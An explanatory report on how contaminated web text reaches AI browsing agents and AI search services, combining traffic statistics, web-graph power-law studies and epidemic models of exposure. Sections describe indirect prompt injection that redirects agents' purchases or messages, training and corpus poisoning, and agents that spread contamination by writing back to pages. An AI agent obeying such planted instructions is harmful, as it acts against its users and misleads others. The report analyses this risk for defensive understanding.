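# Popular web pages as shared sources of contamination for AI browsing agents

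## How does one web page reach many AI agents?

A browsing agent is an AI system that opens web pages to read or act on them while it works on a task. It runs on a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text, and uses the web when the model's knowledge is missing or out of date. AI search services, such as Perplexity and ChatGPT Search, retrieve web pages and have a language model write an answer from them, usually with citations. Both browsing agents and AI search take in text that strangers wrote. Contamination is text, on a page or in a dataset, that misleads or redirects the AI systems that take it in.

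One contaminated page can reach many AI agents because many agents draw on the same sources. Links and visits on the web cluster on a small share of sites, and many agents find pages through the same few search services or run on models trained on the same collections of text. How many agents the contamination reaches, and how fast, depends on the path the text takes from the page to the model.

### From a question to an answer

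Suppose someone asks an AI search service which of two brands of leggings holds up better after fifty washes. *From Public Posts to AI-Search Citations* (Liu, Hong et al., 2026), which compares the sources that ten such services cite, uses this example. The service first rewrites the question into queries that suit a search engine. A search engine looks these up in its index, which holds copies of web pages and data for ranking them, and returns a list of candidates. Another program, the reranker, scores the candidates for relevance and credibility. The service adds the passages it keeps to the model's input alongside the user's question, and the model writes an answer from them. Engineers call this retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG, because the model uses documents retrieved when the question is asked as well as what it learned in training.

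The companies reveal little about how they choose sources, so Liu and colleagues could observe only which pages the services cited. Even so, the citation counts show how much outside text a single question can draw in. Qwen, a Chinese service, averaged 6.5 citations per question, and Grok averaged 52. An agent can also run more searches than the user suspects. An IBM engineer quoted in IBM's *The web's top user?* estimated that one request to a research agent leads to about 20 searches.

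The most important step for contamination is when the passages enter the model's input. The model receives the question and the retrieved text as a single sequence. Developers can label the retrieved text as outside material and train the model to treat it that way, but the model has no fixed barrier between information and instructions like the one in a conventional program that keeps code and data apart.

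A browser agent works in a loop. To buy the leggings, it opens a shop's page, reads the page's text or a screenshot, chooses an action such as clicking or filling in a form, and then reads the page that comes next. Each page can thus influence which page the agent opens afterwards, and a bad one can lead to a wrong action as well as a wrong answer. Some of these actions involve accounts and money. On sites that HUMAN Security protects, 77% of agent activity in 2025 was on product and search pages, 8.8% on account pages and 2.3% on checkout pages, according to the company's *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report* (2026).

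### Three routes, three speeds

A page's text reaches AI agents by three routes: live reading, a shared index or other stored copy, and training data. These routes correspond to the categories that Lee and Becker of Cloudflare used in *Your site, your rules* (July 2026) to sort AI visitors by what they do with a page. "Agent" visitors fetch it to do something for a person right now, "search" visitors store it to answer later questions, and "training" visitors collect it to build a model. Cloudflare sees a large part of the automated traffic to websites because its network sits in front of more than 20% of web domains.

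Live reading is the quickest route. The agent requests the page during its task, so an edit takes effect at the next visit, seconds later if the page is busy. Cleaning the page protects later visits just as quickly, but it doesn't undo what earlier visitors already did or wrote down, such as an answer sent, a purchase made, or a note in an agent's memory. Many live requests also fail. *AI Bot Traffic by Country* (Elbeyoglu, 2026), a marketing firm's analysis of Cloudflare data, found that bots fetching pages for a waiting user got the page they asked for in only 24.4% of requests in October 2026. Sites refused 34.9% of these requests outright, and others led to pages that no longer existed.

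When agents rely on a shared index, a change to a page reaches them only after a crawler, the program that collects pages in bulk, has fetched it and the ranking has picked it up. Liu and colleagues timed this by publishing posts about a concept they had invented, so that no older page could explain its appearance in an answer. Eight of the ten services cited the posts within a week, with delays of 24 hours to more than five days. In a separate trial with a commercial promoter, one service cited a new page within an hour. After a contaminated page is cleaned, how long the index takes to update depends on when the crawler returns, and good figures for this delay are hard to find. Until then, the index can keep supplying the old text to every agent that queries it, even though a person who opens the page sees nothing wrong. In some services, the index determines which page the agent opens,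 and the agent then fetches the current text live.

Training data is the slowest route and the hardest to reverse. A crawler copies the page into a large collection of web text, and developers train a model on that collection and release it, typically months later. After that, the text can affect answers without any agent visiting the page. Cleaning the page doesn't change a model that has already learned from it, and developers can still train later models on a stored copy of the old version. Lee and Becker describe the data as "permanently absorbed", which is a little strong because developers can retrain or replace a model, though the page's owner can't.

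Of the three routes, popularity matters more where a ranking picks the pages than where bulk crawlers collect them. Researchers at Cloudflare and ETH Zurich found that AI crawlers go through whole sites in sequence, including rarely visited pages, according to PPC Land's summary in *Bots now outnumber humans on the web* (2026). An obscure page can therefore enter a training corpus without ever ranking well in a search. Googlebot and Bingbot collect pages for search and for training in the same visit, so a single visit while a page contains bad text can put that text on both routes. Such mixed-purpose crawlers made 39.3% of AI-bot requests in October 2026, by Elbeyoglu's count.

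### False claims, hidden instructions and training poison

False claims are the simplest kind of contamination and need no technical trick. The text looks like ordinary evidence, such as a product review or a report of a finding, and it succeeds if the model repeats it or relies on it. It can reach the model by any of the three routes. The invented concept in Liu and colleagues' experiment was an example.

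In indirect prompt injection, someone hides instructions for AI systems in outside content, such as a web page. A model may follow them as if its user had given them, and a person looking at the page may notice nothing. The danger is greatest for agents that can act, because an instruction can redirect a purchase or a message, while a false claim can only misinform. But Liu and colleagues point out that instructions must come through the retrieval steps intact, whereas a false claim can pass through as normal content.

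Training poison is text meant to change a model while it learns, so that the finished model behaves as the attacker chose. The general term is data poisoning. Security researchers also use "corpus poisoning" for planting documents in the store from which a RAG system retrieves, which changes what the model reads but not the model itself. Many studies of corpus poisoning assume that the attacker can write directly into the store. On the open web, an outsider must instead get a page crawled and ranked, so success rates from those studies do not apply directly.

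For all three kinds, exposure means that one agent takes in one contaminated page, whether or not its behaviour changes. Reach is the share of all agents, or of all page reads, exposed to a given source. If a page reaches 2% of a million agents and one exposure in twenty changes what an agent does, the page exposes 20,000 agents and affects 1,000. Agents that run on the same model are likely to react alike, so a text may affect most agents on one model and hardly any on another.

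Evidence from AI search supports separating whether a page is cited from how much it affects the answer. Liu and colleagues cite earlier studies which traced pages through the process and found that services often visit pages they never cite, and that cited pages leave uneven traces in the answers. In their own posts, they included distinctive names, phrases or numbers as markers that would be recognisable in an answer. In the most successful condition, the markers appeared in 65.7% of later answers. That rate is high, but the topic was deliberately obscure and the planted posts had almost no competition, and about a third of answers still lacked the marker. A citation count alone would overstate a page's effect in such cases. It could also understate a page's effect, since a model may use a claim from a page that it does not cite.

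### How much of the web's traffic comes from agents?

Osmonbekov's *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (2026) reported that bots (automated programs of every sort) made 57.5% of web page requests in June 2026, according to Cloudflare's public traffic counter. Bots still made most page requests at the end of September, when Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) described AI agents as the fastest-growing part of the traffic. Elbeyoglu found that bots made a smaller share, 39.3%, of all requests in October, a count that also includes images, scripts and the data that apps exchange.

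Most of this bot traffic does not come from agents. The total includes search-engine crawlers, price scrapers, uptime monitors, marketing tools and training crawlers. Many accounts nevertheless presented the figure as a measure of agents. SiliconANGLE (2026) attributed the whole bot share to "agentic bots" before adding that older kinds of bot had overtaken people more than a decade ago. *Content Independence Day, one year on*, by Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear of Cloudflare, introduced the figure as a threshold crossed by "agent traffic". The date of the crossing is also doubtful, because people made only 43.5% of page requests in 2025, according to Cloudflare figures quoted by PPC Land, barely above their share in June 2026.

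AI systems fetching a page for a waiting user account for a far smaller share of requests. TechnologyChecker's *AI Crawler Statistics Q3 2026* (2026), which reprints Cloudflare's data, puts that share at 2.56% of AI crawler requests in June 2026 and 3.66% over the third quarter. Elbeyoglu reports 3.9% for October. Cloudflare has twice changed how it sorts requests between training and other purposes, which moved the shares of other categories by several percentage points but left the user-fetch share unchanged.

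The 57.5% is a share of all page requests and the 2.56% is a share of AI crawler requests, so they can't be compared directly. If every automated page request in June had come from an AI crawler, which is certainly false, fetches for users would have made up about 1.5% of page requests, so that is a rough upper limit. The figures for 2025 suggest a lower share. Cloudflare (2025) found that Googlebot made 4.5% of page requests that year and all other AI bots together made 4.2%. About 2% of AI crawling was done for users at the time, so such fetches came to roughly one page request in 500. They grew more than fifteenfold within the year.

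These numbers miss some agents. Osmonbekov notes that detection depends on bots identifying themselves or matching a known pattern. An agent that drives an ordinary browser often does neither, so it may well be counted as a person. The mix also varies widely between sites. Among HUMAN's customers, ChatGPT-User, which opens pages when people ask ChatGPT questions, made up 31.8% of AI-driven traffic in 2025, many times its share on Cloudflare's network. HUMAN's customers are mostly shops, media companies and travel firms, and its list of leading AI bots leaves out Googlebot, which dominates Cloudflare's list. By HUMAN's stricter definition, which covers only systems that navigate pages and carry out tasks, agents made up 1.7% of AI-driven traffic in December 2025.

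A page can reach many agents even if it receives few requests. One crawler visit can place it in an index used to answer thousands of later questions, and one copy in a training corpus can influence every agent that runs on the resulting model. A large number of requests can also have little reach if they are spread over millions of pages that no agent ever consults. A few contaminated pages can reach and change very many agents only if four conditions hold. Attention on the web must be concentrated on a few places. Agents must draw on those same places rather than each using different parts of the web. Outsiders must be able to get contaminated text into those places, which are often the best guarded. Finally, the text must change what an agent does once the agent has taken it in.

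## How concentrated are links and visits on the web?

Researchers measure how concentrated attention on the web is by counting links or visits to a page or site. Links are easier to count because anyone with a crawler can collect them, whereas records of visits mostly belong to browser makers and companies that sell traffic estimates.

The results depend on whether links and visits are counted by page, host or domain. A page is a single address. A host is one named server, such as en.wikipedia.org, and can hold millions of pages. A domain is the registered name above the host, here wikipedia.org, and can include many hosts. *Analysis of the Web Graph Aggregated by Host and Pay-Level Domain* (Funel, 2018) uses a mid-2017 crawl that covered about 1.3 billion hosts but only 91 million domains.

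### How many links do pages receive?

The in-degree of a page is the number of links that point to it. In 2000, Broder, Kumar and colleagues, in *Graph structure in the web*, measured it on two crawls that the search engine AltaVista had made in 1999, of 203 million and 271 million pages. In both crawls, the share of pages with in-degree k was roughly proportional to 1/k^2.1, a power law with an exponent of 2.1. Earlier, smaller crawls had given almost the same exponent, and the pattern also held for links from other sites alone.

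Under this law, pages with 1,000 links are about 126 times rarer than pages with 100 links. For most everyday quantities, such as height, large values become rare faster than this. Nobody is ten times as tall as the average adult, but a web crawl contains many pages with thousands of times the average number of links.

The exponent determines whether the mean and variance of in-degree approach finite limits as a crawl grows. With an exponent of 2.1, the mean is proportional to the sum of k × 1/k^2.1, or 1/k^1.1, over all values of k, which is finite. The variance depends on the mean square, which is proportional to the sum of k² × 1/k^2.1, or 1/k^0.1, and grows without limit. Any exponent above 2 and up to 3 likewise gives a finite mean and an infinite variance. On the real web, in-degree has a maximum, set by the most popular page, so the variance is finite but depends almost entirely on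 the few most-linked pages. With an exponent of 2.1, raising that maximum tenfold makes the mean square about eight times as large.

Small differences in the exponent also change how concentrated links are. In an ideal power law, the top 1% of pages would receive about two-thirds of all links with an exponent of 2.1, but a little under half with an exponent of 2.2.

### Preferential attachment

The best-known explanation for this pattern is preferential attachment, in which new pages tend to link to pages that already have many links. In 2004, Barrat, Barthélemy and Vespignani, in *Traffic-driven model of the World Wide Web graph*, described a model of the web that includes it. The simplest case works as follows:

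1. Pages join the web one at a time, and each new page makes m links to existing pages.
2. Every page has a weight, which is one plus the number of links it has received. The extra one gives a new page some chance of getting its first link.
3. Each new link goes to an existing page with a probability proportional to that page's weight. A page with a weight of 100 is therefore ten times as likely to receive the link as a page with a weight of 10.
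4. After t pages have joined, all the weights add up to about (m + 1)t. A page with weight s then gains links at a rate of ms/((m + 1)t) for each page that joins.

Given the growth rate in the last step, the page that joined in position i has a weight of about (t/i)^(m/(m + 1)), so early pages end up with far more weight than later ones. The number of pages with each weight follows a power law with an exponent of 2 + 1/m. If each page makes ten links, the exponent is 2.1. The smaller AltaVista crawl had about seven links per page, which gives an exponent of 2.14.

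This is a good match, but it doesn't show that people choose links in this way, because other processes produce the same curve. In a model by Kumar and colleagues, which Barrat and colleagues describe, the maker of a new page picks an existing page at random and copies some of its links. Nobody in this model needs to know which pages are popular, because a page with many incoming links appears in more of the lists that people copy from.

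Barrat and colleagues added traffic. In their full model, new links go to pages with many visitors, and each new link to a page also increases the traffic from that page to the pages it links to. A page can therefore become more popular because a page that links to it has. Links and visits follow power laws with the same exponent in this model, but it is less certain that they are so closely related on the real web. Broder and colleagues thought this plausible but saw no evidence of any fundamental relation between the two.

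### The dispute over the power law

Broder and colleagues recognised the power law from a plot with logarithmic axes, where such a law forms a straight line. In 2014, Meusel, Vigna and colleagues objected in *Graph Structure in the Web — Revisited* that almost all distributions look like a line on such a plot. They applied a stricter test to a much larger crawl of 3.6 billion pages and 129 billion links, which the non-profit Common Crawl had made in 2012.

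The test first finds the power law that best fits the upper part of the data, trying every possible starting point. It then estimates how often data from a true power law would fit as badly as the real data do. For in-degree, this would almost never happen. The best fit had an exponent of 2.24, close to the old value, but it began at 1,129 links and so covered only 0.4% of pages. Pages with the very highest in-degrees were also rarer than the fitted power law predicts.

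A crawl can greatly influence which pages rank as the most linked. The top three in this one were the home pages of YouTube, WordPress and Google. Six more of the top ten were YouTube pages on subjects such as privacy, press and copyright, which few people would consider the most popular pages on the web. They ranked high because the crawler had collected 93.1 million pages from YouTube, and pages on one site tend to link to the same few service pages.

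Boldi, Marino and colleagues (2016), in *BUbiNG*, tested the influence of such internal links directly. They used BUbiNG, a crawler they built, to collect three sets of about a billion pages each. They limited a crawl of British sites to 10,000 pages per host, and a worldwide crawl to 100 pages per host to cover as many hosts as possible. For a crawl of the European Union's national domains, they set the limit so high that no host reached it.

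Every page on a host usually links to the home page, so if links inside hosts produce the tail, a limit on pages per host should show up in the in-degrees. As expected, the curve had a sharp step at 10,000 in the British crawl and at 100 in the worldwide one. Boldi and colleagues concluded that internal links to home pages largely shape the tail. In the European crawl, an average page had 143 links, only 25 of them to another host. A page may therefore have a high in-degree because it belongs to a large site, not because many outsiders have chosen to link to it.

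The European crawl clearly failed the test for a power law. The worldwide crawl, in which links between hosts matter more, had a straighter curve, and Boldi and colleagues left open whether it follows a power law. They also warned that crawling outwards from a starting page can make a power law appear even in a network where every page has the same number of links.

Studies disagree about whether links between domains follow a power law. Meusel, Vigna and colleagues (2015), in *The Graph Structure in the Web*, again found no power law for pages or hosts, but did find one when they grouped the pages by domain. Funel's test on the 2017 crawl likewise rejected a power law for hosts and accepted one for domains. However, the accepted law applied only to domains with at least 2,858 links from other domains, about 0.02% of the total, and Funel could not rule out a lognormal distribution, which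 has a heavy tail but a finite variance. Boldi and colleagues rejected a power law for both domains and pages in their European crawl. The studies used crawls of different regions and sizes, so their disagreement may reflect differences between the crawls as much as the structure of the web.

Whether in-degrees follow a power law or a lognormal matters less than it may seem for the reach of contamination, because the link counts are the same either way. In a heavy-tailed distribution, a few items are far larger than the average and hold much of the total, and all of these studies found in-degrees spread over an enormous range. In Funel's domain data, the average domain received links from about 12 others, while the most-linked domain received them from 12.9 million, nearly a third of all domains with any outgoing links.

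### Measuring the unevenness without a curve

One can also measure the unevenness without fitting a curve. In *Decoding the structure of the WWW*, Serrano, Maguitman and colleagues (2006) divided the mean squared in-degree by the mean in-degree for four crawls and called the result the heterogeneity parameter.

| Crawl | Mean in-degree | Highest in-degree | Heterogeneity | Fitted exponent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
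| General, 2001 | 9.3 | 788,632 | 4,299 | 1.9 |
| .uk sites, 2002 | 15.8 | 194,942 | 1,318 | 1.7 |
| General, 2003 | 24.1 | 378,875 | 7,415 | 2.2 |
| .it sites, 2004 | 27.5 | 1,326,744 | 28,270 | 1.6 |

The heterogeneity parameter is the average in-degree (number of incoming links) of the page reached by following a random link. In the 2001 crawl, the average page had 9.3 incoming links, but the page at the end of a random link had about 4,300 on average. If the same links had pointed to pages at random, the figure would have been about 10. Network researchers also use this parameter to predict how easily something spreads.

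The ratio is large in all four crawls, but it varies more than twentyfold between them. Serrano and colleagues took such differences as a warning about crawl bias. A crawler can only follow links forwards, so it tends to miss pages that aren't linked from any page it has already visited, and what it finds depends on where it starts. In the 2001 crawl, 17% of pages led into the web's well-connected core but could not be reached from it, compared with only 0.03% in the Italian crawl. Some of these differences may be real, since the crawls covered different years and countries, but nobody can separate them cleanly from the effects of the crawlers. The values are evidence of great inequality, but they are best not treated as fixed properties of the web.

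### How concentrated are visits?

Links are also an imperfect guide to what people read. When Boldi and colleagues ranked hosts by in-degree, almost all the top hosts were spam or service sites. In the worldwide crawl, gmpg.org had the most incoming links, ahead of www.google.com. Many blog templates refer to gmpg.org in their code, but hardly anyone opens it. Meusel and colleagues mention a Chinese government site that ranks high because every Chinese website must link to it.

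Browser data measure visits more directly. *A World Wide View of Browsing the World Wide Web* (Ruth, Fass and colleagues, 2022) used records from several hundred million people who had agreed to share their Chrome browsing history with Google. On Windows computers, a single site accounted for 17% of all page loads worldwide, and six sites for 25%. The top 100 sites accounted for just under 40%, the top 10,000 for around 70%, and the top million for more than 95%. Time was even more concentrated, with people spending half of it on only seven sites.

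Apart from the very top, these figures are close to a Zipf law, in which the site at rank r has a share proportional to 1/r. Over a million sites, such a law would give the top 100 about 36% of page loads and the top 10,000 about 68%, but the leading site only 7%, well below its real share. Ruth and colleagues found no natural cutoff between popular sites and the long tail.

The Herfindahl index, the sum of the sites' squared shares of page loads, is the probability that two page loads picked at random are on the same site. On Windows it is about 0.03, and nearly all of that comes from the leading site.

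Other data broadly agree. Xavier estimated in *The Web Unpacked* (2024) that 116 domains received a third of all web traffic, using figures from the analytics company SimilarWeb. Ruth and colleagues found less concentration on phones, where ten sites made up a quarter of page loads, partly because people use services such as YouTube and Netflix through apps, and the browser doesn't record that use. The Chrome data cover September 2021 to February 2022, before the release of ChatGPT, and leave out private browsing and people who don't share their history.

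These figures probably overstate how concentrated text reading is. The sites that appeared most often among each country's top six on Windows were Google, YouTube, Facebook, WhatsApp, Roblox and Amazon, which people visit to search, watch, chat, play or shop. An agent looking for an answer has little reason to spend hours on a video site, and loading Google's results page is often only a step towards another page. Popularity also differs by country. Over half of the sites that ranked in the top 1,000 in at least one country did not reach the top 10,000 in any other. A contaminated page on a nationally popular site might therefore reach many people in that country and almost nobody elsewhere.

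### Do language models concentrate traffic further?

If people ask a chatbot instead of searching, they might visit fewer sites, or all follow the same few recommendations. In *Beyond Search*, Gholami, Firullo and colleagues (2026) looked for such effects in two sets of US browsing data.

The first came from a panel run by the research company Comscore. Gholami and colleagues followed 4,394 people who began to use language models regularly between August 2023 and January 2024, and compared them with people who had not yet started. After starting, people visited a larger number of different websites each week. The increase shrank over the following weeks but did not disappear. The models may have led people to new sites, but people may also have started using them for a complicated task, such as planning a trip, that would have taken them to many sites anyway.

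The second set came from 308 Chrome users who installed software that recorded their browsing from May 2025 onwards. Gholami and colleagues used it to see which outside sites people opened in the five minutes after querying a language model or a search engine. People opened an outside site after about 70% of their questions to language models and 64% of their searches. The Herfindahl index of these visits was 0.639 after questions to language models and 0.644 after searches by the same group. Over whole browsing sessions, the index was higher for language models (0.634) than for search (0.630).

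Gholami and colleagues conclude in their summary that traffic from language models is no more concentrated than traffic from search, and the numbers support this. Elsewhere in the draft, they say it is systematically less concentrated. The numbers don't support that claim, because the differences are only half a percentage point and change direction with the length of the window. The draft is also unclear about what the shares measure, since the text defines them by domain but a note to the results defines them by category.

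The index of 0.64 isn't comparable with the 0.03 for all page loads because it measures one person's visits over a short time, when most visits often go to a single site. If a thousand people each went to a different site, each would have an index of 1, although their combined traffic would be widely spread. The study therefore can't show whether language models send many people to the same sites. It also counts only the pages that people opened themselves, not the pages that a model read to write its answer.

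### How search rankings feed popularity back

Search can turn popularity into more popularity. In the original design of Google's ranking, each page has a score, PageRank, that depends on the links it receives:

PR(i) = c × Σ PR(j)/d(j) + (1 − c)

The sum covers every page j that links to page i, and c is a constant between 0 and 1. Each page j divides its score equally among its d(j) outgoing links, so a link counts for more if it comes from a page with a high score and few other links.

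*In-Degree and PageRank of Web pages* (Litvak, Scheinhardt and Volkovich, 2006) showed mathematically why PageRank scores are about as unequal as links. In its model, if the number of links to a page follows a power law, PageRank follows one with the same exponent, and the tails of the two distributions differ only by a constant factor. The model assumes that all pages have the same number of outgoing links and that the scores of the pages linking to a given page are independent. Neither assumption is true of the real web, but the result agreed well with measurements.

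This can create a feedback loop. A page that many other pages link to ranks high, so more people find it. Some of them have websites and link to it, which raises its rank again. A page that starts with no links to it may remain hard to find, however good it is. If every visitor came through one ranking of the whole web, the loop would be very strong.

In practice it may be weaker, because a search engine ranks only the pages that match a query. A person looking for a repair manual for an old washing machine gets pages about that machine, no matter how many links YouTube's home page has. Since people search for very different things, search can also lead them to obscure pages they would never have found by following links from popular ones.

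The browsing data of Gholami and colleagues fit this account. In sessions with a search engine but no language model, people visited 15 to 17 different hosts on average, compared with about six in sessions with neither. However, sessions with searches typically lasted almost two hours, and people visit more sites in longer sessions whatever tools they use. The comparison therefore doesn't show how much of the variety came from search. Variety across queries also doesn't help when very many people or agents ask the same question, because they may all see the same few top results.

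### A popular domain is not a popular page

Most figures on web traffic are for sites or domains, but contamination usually begins on one page. Ruth and colleagues even combined the national versions of a site, such as google.com and google.co.uk, when they compared countries. A site's share of page loads includes all its pages, so a new post on the site doesn't get that whole audience.

Suppose a forum has 100 million pages and accounts for 2% of all page loads on the web. Its average page then receives one in every five billion page loads. Most new posts receive even fewer, because a few popular discussions take much of the forum's traffic. Pages can also lack incoming links. In the 2012 Common Crawl data, 20% of all pages had none, although Meusel and colleagues thought the crawler's choice of starting points explained many of these cases.

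A post on a popular domain can still have advantages over the same text on an unknown one. Crawlers may find it sooner, and search engines may rank it higher. The site may also show it on its home page, where many more people and agents will see it. But these are separate steps and each can fail, so being able to post on a site with a hundred million visitors doesn't guarantee reaching any of them.

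A single page's traffic can understate exposure when the contamination is in something that many pages share. If an attacker changes a site's menu, its page template or an advertisement that appears throughout the site, the attacker's text can appear on millions of pages at once. The domain's total traffic is then a much better guide to exposure. An estimate of reach therefore has to start with identifying which part of the site an outsider can change.

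## How much further does contamination reach from a popular page?

If a fraction p_i of agents' page reads go to page i, then bad text on that page reaches that fraction of reads. Total exposure therefore depends on which pages are contaminated. Contamination may strike pages at random, it may be more likely on pages with more traffic, or an attacker may aim it at the busiest page. The calculations for these cases model exposure using an assumed distribution of reads rather than records of what agents open.

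### Random contamination

Suppose every page has the same probability q of containing bad text, independently of all other pages. Let C_i be 1 for a contaminated page and 0 for a clean one. The contaminated share of all reads is then

X = Σ p_i C_i

Each C_i is q on average and the p_i sum to 1, so X is q × Σ p_i = q on average. If one page in a thousand contains bad text, then on average one read in a thousand is of such a page, whether agents spread their reads evenly or concentrate them on a few pages.

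Traffic does affect how far X can stray from its average. Each C_i has a variance of q(1 − q). Because the pages are independent, their variances add up, each multiplied by the square of the page's share:

Var(X) = q(1 − q) × Σ p_i²

The sum is the Herfindahl index, taken over pages instead of sites. It equals 1/N if N pages have equal traffic, and it rises as traffic becomes more concentrated.

If traffic to a million pages follows a Zipf law, the page at rank r gets a share of 1/(14.39 × r), where 14.39 is the sum of 1/r over all million ranks. The top page gets 6.9% of reads, the tenth gets 0.69%, and the Herfindahl index is 0.0079, compared with 0.000001 if traffic were equal. If one page in a thousand is bad, X averages 0.1% in both cases, but its standard deviation is 0.28 percentage points under the Zipf law and 0.003 with equal traffic.

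Concentrated traffic therefore raises the risk of a very large event without changing the average. Most of the time, the top pages are all clean and X is below 0.1%. But there is about a 0.7% chance that at least one of the seven most-read pages is bad, which is usually enough to push X above 1%. With equal traffic, X could reach 1% only if 10,000 pages were bad instead of the expected 1,000, which practically never happens.

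### Contamination that follows traffic

Random contamination is a poor description of someone who wants an audience. Spammers and attackers have reason to prefer busy pages, and honest mistakes may also be more common where more people write. Suppose instead that a single piece of bad text lands on page i with probability p_i. It then reaches a share p_i of reads, so its expected reach is

Σ p_i × p_i = Σ p_i²

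The expected reach again depends on the Herfindahl index, the sum of squared traffic shares, because a busy page is more likely to receive the contaminating text and also shows it to more readers. Newman's *The spread of epidemic disease on networks* describes the same effect among people, where following a random contact tends to lead to someone with many contacts.

In the Zipf example, the three ways of choosing one page give very different results:

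| Which page is contaminated | Expected share of reads | Compared with a random page |
|---|---|---|
| One picked at random | 0.0001% | 1 |
| One picked in proportion to traffic | 0.79% | about 7,900 times |
| The most-read page | 6.9% | about 69,000 times |

The 0.79% averages very unequal outcomes. Someone who picks a page with probability proportional to its traffic gets the top page only 6.9% of the time, but those picks account for 61% of the average. Half of all picks land on pages ranked below about 750th, each with less than 0.01% of reads. Someone who merely prefers busy pages should therefore usually expect to reach far fewer agents than the average.

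The result is also sensitive to the shape of the curve. If shares fell a little more slowly, in proportion to 1/r^0.8, the top page would have 1.3% of reads and the index would be 0.04%. If they fell a little faster, in proportion to 1/r^1.2, the figures would be 19% and 5%. The expected reach varies more than a hundredfold between two curves that might look similar on a plot, so any real estimate requires measuring what AI tools read or cite.

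### From reads to agents

An agent that makes n independent reads avoids page i with probability (1 − p_i)^n. Its chance of exposure is therefore

1 − (1 − p_i)^n

An agent that makes 20 reads has about a 76% chance of reading the top page in the Zipf example at least once. The chance is 13% for the tenth page, 1.4% for the hundredth and 0.14% for the thousandth. Out of a million such agents, the top page would reach about 763,000 and the thousandth about 1,400.

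For most pages, the chance of exposure is close to n × p_i, so an agent that reads twice as much is about twice as likely to encounter a given page. For the top page, doubling the reads less than doubles the chance, because many of the extra reads are repeat visits. An agent has an even chance of encountering the top page after ten reads, but needs about 10,000 reads for the same chance of encountering the thousandth-ranked page.

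Repeat visits also slightly reduce the share of agents exposed when contamination is random. Under the Zipf law, an agent's twenty reads cover only 18.9 different pages on average. If one page in a thousand is contaminated, 1.87% of agents read at least one contaminated page, compared with 1.98% if all pages get equal traffic. The average number of contaminated reads is the same in both cases, but under the Zipf law more of them are by agents that have already read the contaminated text.

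### Which assumptions fail?

The exposure formula assumes that every agent draws its pages from the same distribution, but real agents work for people with different languages, jobs and questions. In an extreme case, 6.9% of agents might read only the top page while the rest never open it. The page's share of reads would be the same, but it would expose 6.9% of agents instead of 76%. Differences between agents therefore lower the number exposed for a given share of reads. That number rises if agents avoid opening a page twice, because the same reads are then spread over more agents.

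Reads also cluster by question. If thousands of people ask their agents about the same product recall on the same morning, nearly all of those agents may read the same page about it, even if that page gets only a tiny share of the day's reads. For those agents, the relevant p_i is the page's share of reads on that question. A page can therefore be a hub (a source from which very many agents take in content) for one question even if agents almost never read it for others.

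Contamination isn't independent from page to page either. Many pages share an owner or a template, and an attacker can post the same text in hundreds of places. This dependence doesn't change the average of X, but it makes the variance larger than the formula gives. If all pages were either clean or contaminated together, the variance would be q(1 − q), about 126 times the value in the Zipf example. So the formula probably understates the risk of a very large event.

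A share of reads doesn't reflect how long contaminated text stays up. The number of exposures is a page's traffic multiplied by that time. If a page gets a million reads a day and its editors remove the bad text after 86 seconds, it produces about a thousand contaminated reads, as many as a page with a thousand reads a day that stays bad all day. If owners clean pages at a speed proportional to their traffic, popularity gives an attacker no advantage in total exposures, although the exposures come sooner.

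### When agents write back

So far the contamination has stayed on the page where someone put it. But some agents write to the web, for example by posting reviews, answering questions on forums or editing shared documents. If a contaminated page changes what such an agent writes, the agent may contaminate other pages, and these may affect more agents. The process resembles the spread of a disease with two kinds of host, such as malaria, which passes between mosquitoes and people but not directly from one person to another. *Epidemic processes in complex networks* (2014), a review of the field, treats malaria as spreading on a network with links only between the two groups.

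Let k be a page's audience, meaning the number of agent reads it gets per day, and let m be the number of pages an agent reads per day. Angle brackets mark averages, so ⟨k⟩ is the average audience and ⟨k²⟩ is the average of its square. Four rates describe the process:

- a is the rate at which a bad page contaminates an agent, for each daily read.
- b is the rate at which a contaminated agent leaves bad text on a page it uses, also for each daily read.
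- u is the rate at which agents recover, for example because a task ends or a user clears the agent's memory.
- v is the rate at which people clean pages.

Contamination can keep spreading without further help from the attacker if

(a/u) × (b/v) > ⟨k⟩⟨m⟩ / (⟨k²⟩⟨m²⟩)

This is the square of a condition that Gómez-Gardeñes, Latora and colleagues (2007), in *Spreading of sexually transmitted diseases in heterosexual populations*, derived for infections that pass only between men and women. Applying it to agents and pages is an analogy, and no experiment has measured the four rates on the open web. One can see where the condition comes from by following the contamination on a round trip:

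1. A contaminated agent visits busy pages more often than quiet ones. The pages it reaches therefore have an average audience of ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, not ⟨k⟩.
2. A page stays bad for 1/v days on average. In that time, it contaminates about (a/v) × ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩ agents.
3. Agents that read a lot are also more likely to meet a bad page. The agents reached in this way read ⟨m²⟩/⟨m⟩ pages a day on average.
4. Each of them stays contaminated for 1/u days and contaminates about (b/u) × ⟨m²⟩/⟨m⟩ pages.

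Multiplying the results of steps 2 and 4 gives the number of new bad pages for each existing one. The contamination grows if this number is above 1 and dies out if it is below 1.

The condition above applies when a cleaned page or agent can become contaminated again. It depends only on the product of the two transmission rates, so agents that rarely write to pages can still sustain an outbreak if pages influence them strongly enough. If pages and agents instead become immune after they recover, a page can contaminate each agent at most once. Agents must then transmit contamination back to pages at some minimum rate to sustain an outbreak, even if transmission from pages to agents is perfect.

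Agents also differ in how easily a given text influences them, since they run on different models. For diseases that leave survivors immune, Newman showed that the threshold depends only on the average chance of transmission, as long as variation in that chance is unrelated to the number of contacts. This simplification would fail for agents if, say, the ones that read the most pages were also the easiest to mislead.

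### Why heavy tails lower the threshold

The average audience in step 1, ⟨k²⟩/⟨k⟩, equals the total number of reads per day multiplied by the Herfindahl index, which measures how concentrated those reads are on a few pages. Greater concentration therefore helps contamination spread, in addition to helping a single contaminated page reach more agents.

Suppose a million agents each read 20 pages a day from a web of a million pages. If traffic is equal, each page gets 20 reads a day, and the threshold is 1/(20 × 20), or one in 400. If agents and pages both recover after a day on average, and a and b are equal, each must exceed 5%. Under the Zipf law, the pages an agent reads get an average of about 159,000 reads a day. The threshold falls to one in 3.2 million, and a and b must each exceed 0.056%. With ten times as many agents and pages, the threshold would be about seven times lower still.

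In *Epidemic spreading in scale-free networks* (2001), Pastor-Satorras and Vespignani found this effect in networks with only one kind of member. They wanted to explain why computer viruses persisted at low levels for so long. In records of 814 viruses from 1996 to 2000, the characteristic lifetime was 14 months for some types and six to nine months for another, although anti-virus software was usually available within days or weeks. Standard theory could not explain this well, because it predicted that an infection would spread widely if it was above its threshold and die out quickly if it was below.

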